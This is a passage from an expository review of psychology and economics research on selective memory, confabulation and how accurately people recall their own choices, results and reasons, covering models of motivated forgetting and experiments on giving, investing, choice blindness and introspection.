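Bénabou and Tirole also explain why someone might gain from forgetting. People often put off what they planned to do, because immediate effort weighs more heavily than a later benefit. Greater confidence can offset this. Suppose the trainee's project is worth 100 to her if it succeeds, and a complaint has lowered her chance of success to 40%. When planning ahead, she would want to attempt the project if the effort counted for less than 40 on the same scale. On the day, she values the future benefit at only 70% of its worth, so she starts only if the effort counts for less than 28.

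If she forgets the complaint, she will start more often. This helps her when the effort costs between 28 and 40, and harms her when it costs more than 40. How often it harms her depends on how much she trusts her memory:

- If she trusts it completely, she thinks her chance of success is 80% and attempts projects that cost up to 56. If all costs are equally likely, the harm outweighs the benefit, and she is better off remembering the complaint.
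- If she knows that she always forgets complaints, recalling none tells her nothing. She puts her chance of success at 60% and attempts projects that cost up to 42. The harm is now small, so she is better off forgetting.

Remembering complaints and forgetting them can both be stable habits. A trainee who usually remembers complaints has good reason to trust her memory, which makes forgetting dangerous. If she usually forgets them, she has learned not to trust her memory, so forgetting is fairly safe. Bénabou and Tirole find that when forgetting takes no effort, both habits are stable only for people with an intermediate tendency to put things off. People with a weak tendency always remember, and those with a strong one always forget.

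The model does not require people to be able to erase memories at will. The trainee could dwell on praise, avoid the colleague who passed on the complaint, or look for reasons to think the complaint unfair. The model would still work if people could only strengthen memories, because they could rehearse good news more than bad.

Like the philosophers who describe self-deception as happening over time, Bénabou and Tirole separate the trainee who forgets the complaint from her later self, who relies on her memory. For this separation to work, they assume that when she forgets the complaint, she also forgets what it took to forget it. They call this a simplification, since a real person might remember avoiding her colleague without being sure why.

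The assumption that people cannot invent memories is more limiting for the study of reports, because it rules out confabulation. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, Chew and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2020 model in which people can also remember good news they never received. In that model, people who get enough satisfaction from thinking well of themselves may deceive themselves even if they never put things off.

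Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective memory equilibrium*, study how selective memory affects people as they gain experience. If a person is equally likely to recall every experience, her forgetting has no long-run effect. If she is more likely to recall the times she did well at a task, she will keep underestimating how hard it is and attempt it too often. More feedback does not correct the error, because she remembers the new feedback just as selectively.

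These models mostly concern news about ability, while a report about past reasoning concerns motives. The model in *Willpower and personal rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) is more relevant because it assumes that people remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly, and so draw inferences about themselves from what they did. For example, a woman who remembers turning down several promotions might conclude that she never wanted to manage people. Her actions are easier to remember than her reasons, but they fit more than one explanation, and her present goals could influence which one she prefers.

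### What the models predict

These models are hard to tell apart by looking at a single account. Their predictions differ more when someone's incentives, awareness or goals change.

Accuracy incentives should reduce the bias, but their timing matters. A reward offered in November might make Nadia search her memory more thoroughly, but it can't restore what she didn't retain. A reward announced before she made the decision could improve both retention and recall. Kunda reviews experiments that show a similar pattern. People who expected to justify their views were less biased if they knew this before they saw the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards. These experiments tested judgements, such as guilt in a simulated murder trial, rather than memory for one's own reasoning. Kunda also notes that incentives can help only if people have a better method available, and she thinks the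 lack of one is why incentives have failed to remove hindsight bias.

Awareness that memory is selective should change what people conclude from their memories more than what they remember. If Omar learns his true retention rates, he will still recall 4.8 reasons for and 1.6 against on average, but he should stop treating them as a fair sample. An experimenter could test this by asking people to list their reasons and estimate how many of each kind are missing from the list. Bénabou and Tirole's model also suggests that awareness could make the omissions worse, because a person who discounts her memories has less to fear from forgetting bad news.

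Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, immediately wrote down any fact or thought that went against his general results, because he had noticed that he forgot such things more easily than favourable ones. This habit helped him retain unwelcome evidence, so he had less need to guess later how much of it he had forgotten.

The direction of the bias should change when a person's goal changes, and sometimes when only the circumstances change. Bénabou and Tirole consider tasks where a person gains little by doing better than a pass. A student who thinks he is brilliant may be tempted not to study for such an exam, so he can benefit from playing down his past successes. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. The same student might exaggerate those successes before a task where more confidence would make him work harder. The null result from Patihis and colleagues counts against the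 broadest form of this prediction, though most of these models concern lost memories rather than invented ones.

The effect should also depend on when the goal changes. If Omar had wanted to find flaws in his decision from the start, his case for the job would look 43% favourable. Suppose he first wanted to defend the decision, and so retained 80% of the reasons for the job and 40% of those against. When he later looks for flaws, he recalls all the reasons against that he retained but only half of those in favour. On average he recalls 2.4 reasons for and 1.6 against, which is 60% favourable. The two biases cancel out, so his account has the same balance as his original reasons, although he recalls only four of the ten.

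## Experiments on memory for one's own choices and results

Omar's goal changed only after he had stored his reasons, so the new goal could affect what he recalled but not what he had retained. In 1978, Richard Anderson and James Pichert created the same situation with a story. They had students read about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's house, while imagining themselves as either a burglar or a home buyer. Some details of the house would interest a burglar, such as a coin collection, and others would matter to a buyer, such as a leaking roof. After the students wrote down what they remembered, Anderson and Pichert asked some of them to switch roles and try again without rereading the story.

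In their second account, students who switched roles added details that mattered in the new role and dropped some that had mattered only in the old one. They had already read the story when they switched, so the new role must have changed what they retrieved, or at least what they thought worth writing down. Details such as a leaking roof don't flatter anyone, so a goal can shape recall even when the person has no self-image to protect.

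The students were remembering a story rather than something they had done. To study memory for people's own conduct, researchers record what each person chose or how well they did, wait a while, and then ask them to recall it, usually paying them for accuracy. The record serves the same purpose as Nadia's notes, except that the person remembering didn't write it.

### Remembering how much one gave

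Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, recruited 3,190 people for five experiments and analysed the answers of 2,235. Most of the rest had failed comprehension checks or suspected that parts of the setup weren't real. The results held when the researchers included everyone.

Each participant made five decisions about how to split a sum of money, each with a different anonymous stranger. In the laboratory experiments, they then spent about five minutes on a numeracy test, and the online experiments followed much the same procedure. Participants then answered a surprise question about what percentage they had given away on average. Those in the laboratory earned five Swiss francs for a sufficiently accurate answer, while those online lost 2% of a bonus for each percentage point of error.

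In every experiment but the first, participants said what they considered a fair split before making any decisions. This let the researchers separate people who gave less than they thought fair from people who met their own standard, however low. The table shows how far recall shifted towards generosity in the experiments where people chose freely. The shifts are given as Cohen's *d*, which measures an average difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

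| Experiment | Participants | Gave less than their own standard | Met their own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (laboratory) | 234 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Third (online) | 604 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Fourth (online) | 709 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Only people who gave less than they themselves considered fair remembered giving more than they did. People who gave little but considered that fair remembered the amount accurately.

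People who gave more than they considered fair did not tend to remember giving less, and their errors were split about evenly between too high and too low. This is evidence against the explanation that people forgot what they gave and assumed, without any motive, that they had done what they consider fair. The tendency of people who gave less than their standard to remember giving more also held when the researchers left out everyone who never gave anything. This suggests it was not just a floor effect, in which someone who gave nothing can only err upwards.

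Lying is harder to rule out. Participants knew that the researchers could see their real choices and that a wrong answer would cost them money. Carlson and colleagues think this makes lying unlikely, but they accept that some people might give up a little money to claim they had been generous.

In the last experiment, the researchers required each participant to move a slider to the amounts that someone in the fourth experiment had freely chosen, in the same order. The researchers also told participants that they were not responsible for the result. If the wish to feel fair produces the error, the error should disappear when people have no choice.

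The 217 people whose forced transfers fell below their own standard still remembered giving more than they had, with an effect of 0.28. The effect was 0.05 among the 138 who said they felt no responsibility and 0.50 among the 79 who said they felt some.

This division fits the motivational account well, but the researchers assigned the forced transfers and did not control who felt responsible. They acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who skimmed the instructions might both feel responsible and have to guess what she gave.

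A comparison of matched pairs avoids that problem. Among the people who chose freely, 181 gave less than they thought fair, and their recall shifted by 0.42 toward greater generosity. The 181 strangers who had to repeat those same choices shifted by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The amounts themselves therefore don't explain the shift, which is good evidence that choosing freely mattered. But this is only half of a changed-direction test, because the researchers removed a motive but never gave anyone a reason to remember being stingier than they were.

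Charlotte Saucet and Marie Claire Villeval published a similar experiment in 2019 with a somewhat different result. Their participants chose between two ways of dividing money and later tried to recall what the other person had received. They remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones, but this difference disappeared when a computer picked the options. Paying participants for accuracy improved recall only of the altruistic choices. Participants who misremembered an amount showed no clear tendency to exaggerate their generosity.

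The two findings are compatible, because Carlson and colleagues asked people for an average. Suppose someone gave 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, an average of 20%. If she forgets the two lowest amounts and remembers the others perfectly, she will report 30%. Her answer is wrong even though she remembers those three amounts correctly, as with Omar's lopsided list of reasons. Carlson and colleagues also found that people misremembered more often when their choices had varied, which is what selective forgetting would produce.

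The best-known claim in this area has weaker support than either of these results. In 2016, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported "unethical amnesia". People remembered their own cheating less vividly than their honest behaviour, and those who imagined themselves cheating in a story later remembered the story less well. In 2018, Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Felipe De Brigard could not reproduce the result for imagined cheating.

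Their replication did not cover real cheating. A Harvard investigation later found Gino responsible for research misconduct in four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct. Those findings don't show a problem with the 2016 data, but the claim needs an independent replication with real cheating before anyone relies on it. Even if the claim holds, a faint memory is not necessarily a distorted one. Carlson and colleagues point out that someone can only vaguely remember tipping a barista without remembering the tip as bigger than it was.

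### Test scores and investments

A small gift to a stranger may matter little to people's self-image, and they had to remember it for only a few minutes. Intelligence tests affect self-image more directly. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an intelligence test and tracked how it affected their beliefs. Good news had a lasting effect, but the initial effect of bad news faded. People also recalled good feedback better than bad.

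People did take in the bad news at first, so ignoring or misreading it can't entirely explain their later optimism. In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025) add that people with poor scores were more likely to say they could not recall their results, although another answer would always have paid better. Zimmermann also found that paying people to hold accurate beliefs reduced the bias, as Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict if the unwelcome feedback was still in memory.

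Soo Hong Chew, Wei Huang and Xiaojian Zhao, who in 2020 proposed the model in which people can remember good news they never received, also looked for such memories. Several months after an intelligence test, they asked people about questions from the test, mixed with questions that had not been on it. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues summarize three results in *I would not have done that*: people remembered their answers as more accurate than they had been, claimed never to have seen questions they had got wrong, and remembered correctly answering questions they had never been asked.

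The third result can't be selective forgetting, because there was nothing to forget. But these errors may also occur without a motive. A student who is usually good at such puzzles could reasonably guess that she solved this one, and a puzzle she never solved may have left her with less to remember. The guess would count as confabulation if she mistook it for a memory.

Gödker and colleagues studied memory for investment results, which depend on luck as well as judgement. In the first of their three experiments, 229 people, mostly students in Hamburg, chose between a risky stock and a bond. They then watched twelve results from the stock, some gains and some losses, for two seconds each. Some people reported right away how many of each they had seen, and others did so a week later. Nobody knew the memory test was coming. Correct answers could earn up to 120 euros, though only three people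 in each session, chosen at random, received any bonus.

Among people who had bought the stock, those who answered immediately overstated their gains by 0.27 on average and understated their losses by 0.28. Those who answered a week later overstated gains by 0.89 and understated losses by 0.73. People were randomly assigned to answer immediately or wait, so the larger errors must come from something that happened during the week. Paying more attention to gains while watching would have affected both groups equally.

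The errors affected later decisions. After a week, 42% of these investors put more money into the stock even though the results they had seen favored the bond, compared with 21% of those who decided immediately. In the third experiment, 487 people could bet up to 100 points that they had picked the better of two stocks. Among people who had picked the worse one, those relying on week-old memories bet 46 points on average, while those who could see the list of results bet 32. Seeing the list reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

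The second experiment, with 498 people, was meant to show that a motive was responsible. The researchers raised the reward for accurate recall from 8 to 50 pounds or dollars for one group. For another group, they assigned the stock at random, so that its results would not reflect the owner's judgement. The table shows the average error in the number of gains recalled. Each figure for immediate recall is the delayed figure minus the reported difference.

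| Condition | Immediate recall | Recall after a week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice, ordinary reward | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Own choice, high reward | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Assigned stock, ordinary reward | −0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Gödker and colleagues conclude that people show the bias only when they chose the stock themselves, because the error for assigned stocks after the delay (0.18) does not differ reliably from zero. But a week's delay shifted memory by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The groups differed mainly at the start, when people with an assigned stock undercounted their gains. If the change over the week reveals the effect of memory, as the researchers argue, these results give little reason to think that choosing mattered.

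The evidence from the high reward is a little better. The high reward reduced the effect of the delay by about a third, but the difference between 0.32 and 0.48 may be due to chance. The researchers also report that the high reward reduced the error among people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring a tendency to flatter oneself, but not among those who scored low. That fits the idea that people suppress unwelcome results when they have little reason to be accurate. However, the comparison combines people who had waited a week with people who had just seen the results, so it does not show that the high reward restored faded memories.

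### Deciding again instead of remembering

A person who can't remember what she chose can infer it from what she would choose now. This often gives the right answer, because people's preferences change slowly, but it fails when she has learned something since. Hindsight bias can arise this way. Sawa and colleagues cite experiments in which people misremember their own predictions of elections and Super Bowls once they know the results. The researchers also ran three experiments of their own, with 500 people in the analysis, to test whether the same thing happens with choices made only minutes earlier.

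In the first experiment, 300 people played a game in which they searched a six-by-six grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for each white square they touched. After four rounds, the researchers surprised them by asking them to repeat their guesses from the first round in the same order, and offered two dollars for success and one dollar for coming close. This time, the screen showed where all the black squares were.

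People touched an average of 13.8 white squares in the first round, but only 8.6 when they tried to repeat what they had done. The memory test typically came just over two minutes after the first round. Before trying to repeat their guesses, a separate group of 49 people estimated how many white squares they had touched. Their estimates were also far too low, averaging 7.3 instead of 12.5.

The players were partly aware of this. When asked, 60% said they had touched fewer white squares in the repeat than in the original round. But those who thought they had touched the same number had touched about five fewer.

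Half the players had symmetrical boards in the later rounds and learned to use the symmetry, but they made almost the same error in remembering their first round as the other players. The researchers had expected a difference, because if these players had rebuilt their first round from what they now knew, they should have remembered fewer mistakes than the others. There was also a simpler explanation for the missing mistakes. More mistakes meant more clicks, so people who forgot some of their clicks would reproduce fewer mistakes.

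Sawa and colleagues designed the second game to avoid that problem, so players made the same number of clicks whether their memory was good or bad. In each of 60 rounds, 100 players picked one of three boxes. One box contained gems, which earned points, and the other two contained worthless stones. Each box was labelled with a random word and the number of items inside, from one to five. After each pick, players saw what was in all three boxes. They did not know that one position, such as the left, never held gems. Players then saw the same 60 sets of boxes again and earned three points each time they picked the box they had picked before.

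Players reproduced 70% of the choices that had won them gems and 63% of the choices that had won them stones. Guessing would have given about 33% for both.

The seven-point gap could arise without motivated memory. Suppose a player remembers 48% of her choices, and remembers wins and losses equally well. For the rest, she chooses again, picking the gems 43% of the time and dividing her other picks evenly between the two boxes of stones. She will reproduce 70% of her winning choices and 63% of her losing ones, the same rates as the real players.

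By picking at random, she would find the gems in a third of the rounds, so she would need some knowledge to find them 43% of the time. If she avoided the position without gems as often as the real players did, her rate would rise to 38%. A vague memory of where the gems had turned out to be could raise it to 43%.

Players' mistakes show that they did decide again at least some of the time. The most useful cases are rounds in which a player had found the gems but later picked a different box. Both other boxes had held stones, so neither answer made the player look better. Players guessing blindly would have picked the position that never held gems half the time, but they picked it only 40% of the time. Presumably it seemed like a choice they would not have made, although in the early rounds they had no reason to avoid it.

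The numbers on the boxes had a similar effect. Players had originally preferred boxes with higher numbers, which makes sense because a box with five gems is worth more than a box with two. When they failed to reproduce a choice, they picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes 65% of the time.

Players also seemed to forget that they had needed to learn. In the original game, they picked the position without gems less and less often. When they tried to repeat their choices, they avoided it about equally throughout, as though they had known about it from the start. Nadia makes this kind of error when she says that anyone could see the firm was in trouble.

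In the third experiment, another 100 players were given the rule before the memory test, and a green highlight showed which box had held the gems. Anyone deliberately exaggerating their wins could now do so easily, but the gap stayed the same, at 69% and 62%. These players also reproduced their gradual learning much more accurately. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people may mistake a box's attractiveness for a memory when the answer is hidden, but can tell why the box looks attractive and partly correct for it when the answer is shown.

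Players also rated their confidence, averaging 64 out of 100 when they correctly remembered a winning choice and 59 when they correctly remembered a losing one. Someone who relied only on the players' more confident memories would therefore learn of somewhat more successes than failures, even if every memory was accurate.

The seven-point gap could still come from wanting to have done well, from rewards strengthening memory, or from deciding again. The analysis of mistakes shows only that deciding again contributes. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell half of the players that people who make many mistakes early on are the most flexible thinkers. Motivated players in that group should then remember more of their mistakes, while players who are only deciding again should still favour the boxes that look sensible now.

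Deciding again might also explain some of what Carlson and colleagues found. They ruled out the possibility that people rebuilt their choices from their standard of fairness, but people may instead rebuild them from what they would give now. Someone who gave less than she thought fair might regret it within minutes and be ready to give more. If she answers with what she would give now, she will overstate her generosity without trying to protect her self-image. Someone who gave more than she had to and is still happy with that would answer accurately.

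This explanation also fits the accuracy of the strangers who had to copy someone else's choices, since they had made no decision that they could make again. It fits less well with the people who had no choice, felt responsible anyway, and misremembered most. Researchers could test it by asking participants to make one more decision just before the memory test. If the amount they choose then predicts the memory error as well as the broken standard does, the case for a motive becomes much weaker.

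### Mood and the state of the market

Mood congruence is the tendency to remember things that match one's present mood, so a cheerful person remembers good days more easily. Since most people are in a reasonably good mood most of the time, this tendency could make their memories look self-serving on average. Gödker and colleagues treat it as part of a broader alternative to the motivational explanation, in which people remember experiences that resemble their present situation.

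Evidence from real investors supports this rival explanation. *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that when the market rises, investors remember their past experiences more positively and expect higher returns. Their memories explained differences in their expectations better than their actual experiences did. According to VoxChina's summary of the study, which has the same title, negative memories dominate when the market falls.

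Investors presumably want to think well of themselves in both rising and falling markets. If anything, they need comforting memories more when they are losing money, yet that is when they remember the bad times. A simple wish to feel good can't explain this reversal. A falling market changes people's mood and also resembles earlier falling markets, so we can't tell from this finding whether the mood or the similarity brings the bad memories back.

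This pattern matters for the changed-direction test because a memory error can reverse when circumstances change, even if the person's goal stays the same. Researchers who give people a new goal therefore need to check that they haven't also changed people's moods. For example, telling someone that introverts succeed might change both which memories she wants to recall and how she feels.

Mood congruence could explain why Zimmermann's participants gradually forgot bad feedback, if their disappointment wore off and their usual good mood made better news easier to recall. It could also explain why Gödker's investors remembered more gains after a week, whether or not they had chosen the stock. But it poorly explains the experiments on giving. People who have just broken their own standard of fairness should feel worse than people who kept it, and that mood should help them remember how little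 they gave.

The box game is also hard to explain by mood. Mood might help a player remember more wins than losses, but it wouldn't explain which of two boxes of stones she would wrongly choose.

### What a log of choices leaves out

All these experiments depend on facts that a computer can store, such as an amount of money, a test score or a click on the left-hand box. They are therefore much more exact than Nadia's notes, but they test memory for what people did or how they fared, not why they did it.

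Memory for a choice and memory for its reasons can fail separately. In the box game, Sawa and colleagues can show from players' clicks that they tended to prefer higher numbers. A player might correctly remember choosing a box marked "Stairs (4)" and say that she liked the word. Researchers could confirm her choice from the log and infer from the overall pattern that the number probably influenced her, but they could not tell from either whether she had considered the word in that round.

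Carlson and colleagues come closer to a record of reasons because they asked people what was fair before the decisions began. But knowing what someone considered fair doesn't show why she gave less. Someone who said 40% would be fair, gave 20%, and correctly remembers giving 20% may say that she needed the money or that the stranger would have done the same to her. Either explanation is consistent with everything the researchers recorded.

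## Experiments on memory for one's own reasons and attitudes

Researchers can check people's explanations more directly by controlling one possible influence. They show a feature to some people and withhold it from others, measure how much it changes their choices, and then ask everyone what affected their decisions. The measured effect shows how much the feature mattered, though usually only for the group as a whole.

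In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded from a series of small experiments that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgements. In their view, people explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as they would explain somebody else's.

### Causes that people never noticed

In the best-known of these experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

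They gave these answers moments after choosing, so they had little time to forget anything. Another experiment separates forgetting from lack of access more clearly. Students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, memorizing the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they did not know the pairs had influenced their answers and almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

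Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then tested whether people know any more about their own reasons than a stranger could guess. They asked women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things:

- whether the file said she was attractive
- whether it said she had an excellent academic record
- whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
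- whether it said she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each of the five things had affected each rating. Because the researchers had varied all five independently, they could calculate the actual average effect of each. Another group, the observers, never saw a file and guessed how such facts would affect them. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

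| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but the observers guessed those effects just as well (0.98). For the other three judgements, both groups made similar errors. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

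This is a good standard, but the experiment applies it crudely. Each correlation compares group averages for only five things, so it can't show whether an individual reader knew what had affected her. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear signs that readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

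A deeper objection is that the experiments asked for information people never had. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that when researchers ask about something a person never attended to, she has to infer an answer. For example, a shopper who never thought "this pair is on the right" has no such thought to remember. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people who cite the stocking experiment as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

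If the objection is right, the stocking experiment shows the first of the five failures, never having had access to one's reasons, and provides little evidence about memory. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose mostly trivial situations, so that people would have no reason to protect their self-image, and people still gave confident, false explanations. An inaccurate explanation is therefore weak evidence that a motive biased it.

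Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations of a choice to become more stereotyped as time passes. Right after choosing, people at least know what was in front of them, and may name the real cause if it seems plausible. Later they may forget that cause, or invent one that fits their ideas about why people do such things.

### Thinking aloud and reporting afterwards

Ericsson and Simon distinguish concurrent reports, which people give while they are thinking, from retrospective reports, which they give afterwards. In their account, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once, and thinking aloud puts some of those items into words. Some of this information also passes into long-term memory, but storing a new item takes about eight to ten seconds of attention. Much is lost before it can be stored, so a retrospective report can draw only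 on what remains.

Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. If she thinks aloud, she might mention 315, the product of 7 and 45, when she reaches it. An hour later she may remember only the answer. But if she adds 3 and 4, she can't say how she got the sum even as she does it, because she recalls it directly from memory. With practice, people also become unable to report the intermediate steps of longer tasks, because those steps stop passing through short-term memory.

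The wording of a question also affects what the answer shows about memory. If an experimenter asks "did you use this as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. It is much better evidence of memory if the person mentions a specific subgoal unprompted. A general question, such as how the person did a whole series of tasks, encourages theorizing. When Nadia's friend asks why she turned down the job, he is asking for an explanation. He would learn more about her memory by asking what she remembers thinking on the evening she decided.

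Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared the two kinds of report on the same tasks. In one task, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Some thought aloud, while others worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards, with either their answer or the original problem in front of them. The table shows the average number of statements per problem.

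| Type of report | Early steps | Final steps | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | 3.6 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| Afterwards, with the answer in view | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Afterwards, with the problem in view | 5.2 | 1.2 | 13.3 |

Students who saw only their answer forgot most of the early steps within moments but remembered most of the final ones. Those who saw the problem again reported more early steps than the students who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that they reconstructed many of these steps, since a student who can see the numbers can easily work out what she must have done. Some could be real steps that the students thinking aloud had no time to mention.

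Thinking aloud can also change how people think. It lowered accuracy on the addition task by 14 percentage points. When students had to pick the better of two gambles, it raised accuracy by 20 points, although Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that it should make no difference. The researchers suggest that students may have taken more care because someone was listening. A concurrent report may therefore be more complete, but record somewhat different reasoning from what the person would have done silently. Nadia's notes have the same weakness if writing down her reasons changed how she weighed them.

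None of these students had a stake in remembering early steps or late ones, so the losses show ordinary forgetting. But the forgetting left gaps, which the students readily filled when they could. A goal could affect how someone fills such a gap even if it didn't affect what she forgot.

### Remembering old attitudes and skills

In an experiment published in 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student in each group, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side.

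The arguments made students who had opposed busing much less opposed, and turned most of those who had supported it against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked all the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the researchers had those opinions on file and would check.

Students in a comparison group remembered their opinions accurately, but those who had been through the discussion remembered their earlier opinions as much like their new ones. According to Nisbett and Wilson's account, the original supporters of busing remembered having been against it on average, and remembered being more opposed than the original opponents remembered being. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind. Several said it had given them more support for the view they had always held.

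The experiment resembles a changed-direction test because the direction of the error depended on which way the students had been persuaded, but the researchers changed the students' opinions, not their goals. A student who assumes that her opinions rarely change can reasonably infer her old opinion from her new one. She might also dislike the thought of having given in to someone her own age. Both explanations predict that she will remember her old opinion as matching her new one, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

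Michael Conway and Michael Ross found the opposite kind of error in 1984. They recruited students who wanted to improve their study skills and randomly assigned them to a course or a waiting list. Everyone rated their skills at the start and tried to recall those ratings at the end. Students who took the course recalled their initial ratings as lower than they were, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course did not improve students' grades, but course participants later remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

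The title of Conway and Ross's paper, *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, suggests a motive. Students who have put work into a course want it to have helped, and remembering a worse start than they had lets them believe it did, even though the memory is unflattering.

Ross later offered the more general explanation that people start from what they know about themselves today and apply a theory of how much they have changed. People usually assume that their opinions are stable, so they remember too little change, but they assume that a study skills course works, so they remember too much. This explains both experiments without assuming any motive, whereas a simple tendency to judge the past by the present explains only the busing experiment.

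The random assignment shows that taking the course caused the error, but the course gave students both a motive to believe they had improved and a theory that they had. Researchers could separate these by telling some students, after the course but before the memory test, that such courses don't work. Those students would still have put in the effort, and might want even more to believe the course had helped, but they would have less reason to infer that they had started out worse. If they still misremembered their earlier skills as worse, a theory of change would be a poor explanation.

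### Memory for the options and swapped choices

People also misremember the options they chose between. In 2000, Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson asked people to choose between options that each had good and bad features, such as two job candidates. They later showed people a list of features and asked which option each had belonged to. People tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected. Researchers call this choice-supportive memory.

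This comes close to misremembering a reason. If Nadia wrongly remembers that her old firm offered more holiday than the new one, she will probably cite the holiday as a reason for staying. But her error might come from a sensible guess. People usually choose options for their good features, so someone who has forgotten which option had a good feature can guess that it was the one she chose. This guess will favour her choice whether or not she wants to defend it.

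In a 2003 follow-up, Mather and colleagues found that people didn't favour options that the experimenter had assigned to them. This rules out a general preference for whatever one ends up with, but people could still be guessing that the options they chose had good features, since an assigned option gives no reason for that guess. A more informative comparison would be an option that a sensible friend had picked, which would support the same guess without giving the person a decision of her own to defend.

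In 2007, Linda Henkel and Mather misled some people about which option they had chosen. Those people's memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen. They had read the features and made their real choice before they heard the false information, so the bias towards the wrong option must have arisen later. This is strong evidence that people can reconstruct the reasons for a choice when they recall it. But a person who believes she chose an option has both a reason to defend it and a reason to guess that it had the better features.

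Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues misled people more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. Even counting swaps that people said afterwards they had suspected, the share was no more than about a quarter.

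The researchers call this choice blindness. People explained the swapped choices with about as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as earrings, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. If they were sincere, these explanations are confabulations. Some people may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, but this is less likely for those who praised the earrings.

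Later experiments tested whether a swap affects memory as well as explanation. Philip Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson reported in 2015 that people recognized faces from swapped pairs as well as faces from other pairs, but were worse at remembering which face they had chosen from the swapped pairs.

Giving reasons for a swapped answer can strengthen the swap's effect. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to a political survey. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was much larger among those who had been asked to argue for the altered answers as well as confirm them.

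These results resemble the case of Ike, who believed his own false diary entry, except that here someone else forged the record. They also suggest that giving one explanation can affect later ones. If Nadia tells several friends that she turned down the job because the firm was in trouble, she may come to believe it more firmly each time, even if she first said it only because it sounded sensible. This can happen without a goal, though a goal could influence which explanation she gives first.

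### When people report their reasons accurately

People do much better at reporting how they weighed features they could see. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

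Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing a choice on a single attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had actually given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. Another version used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

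The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 in one on films. About half the participants in the home experiments, and a smaller number in the film experiment, had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17% by chance.

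Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed new observers all of one participant's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. The participants were more accurate, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This test is harder than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because Nisbett and Bellows's observers saw none of the choices.

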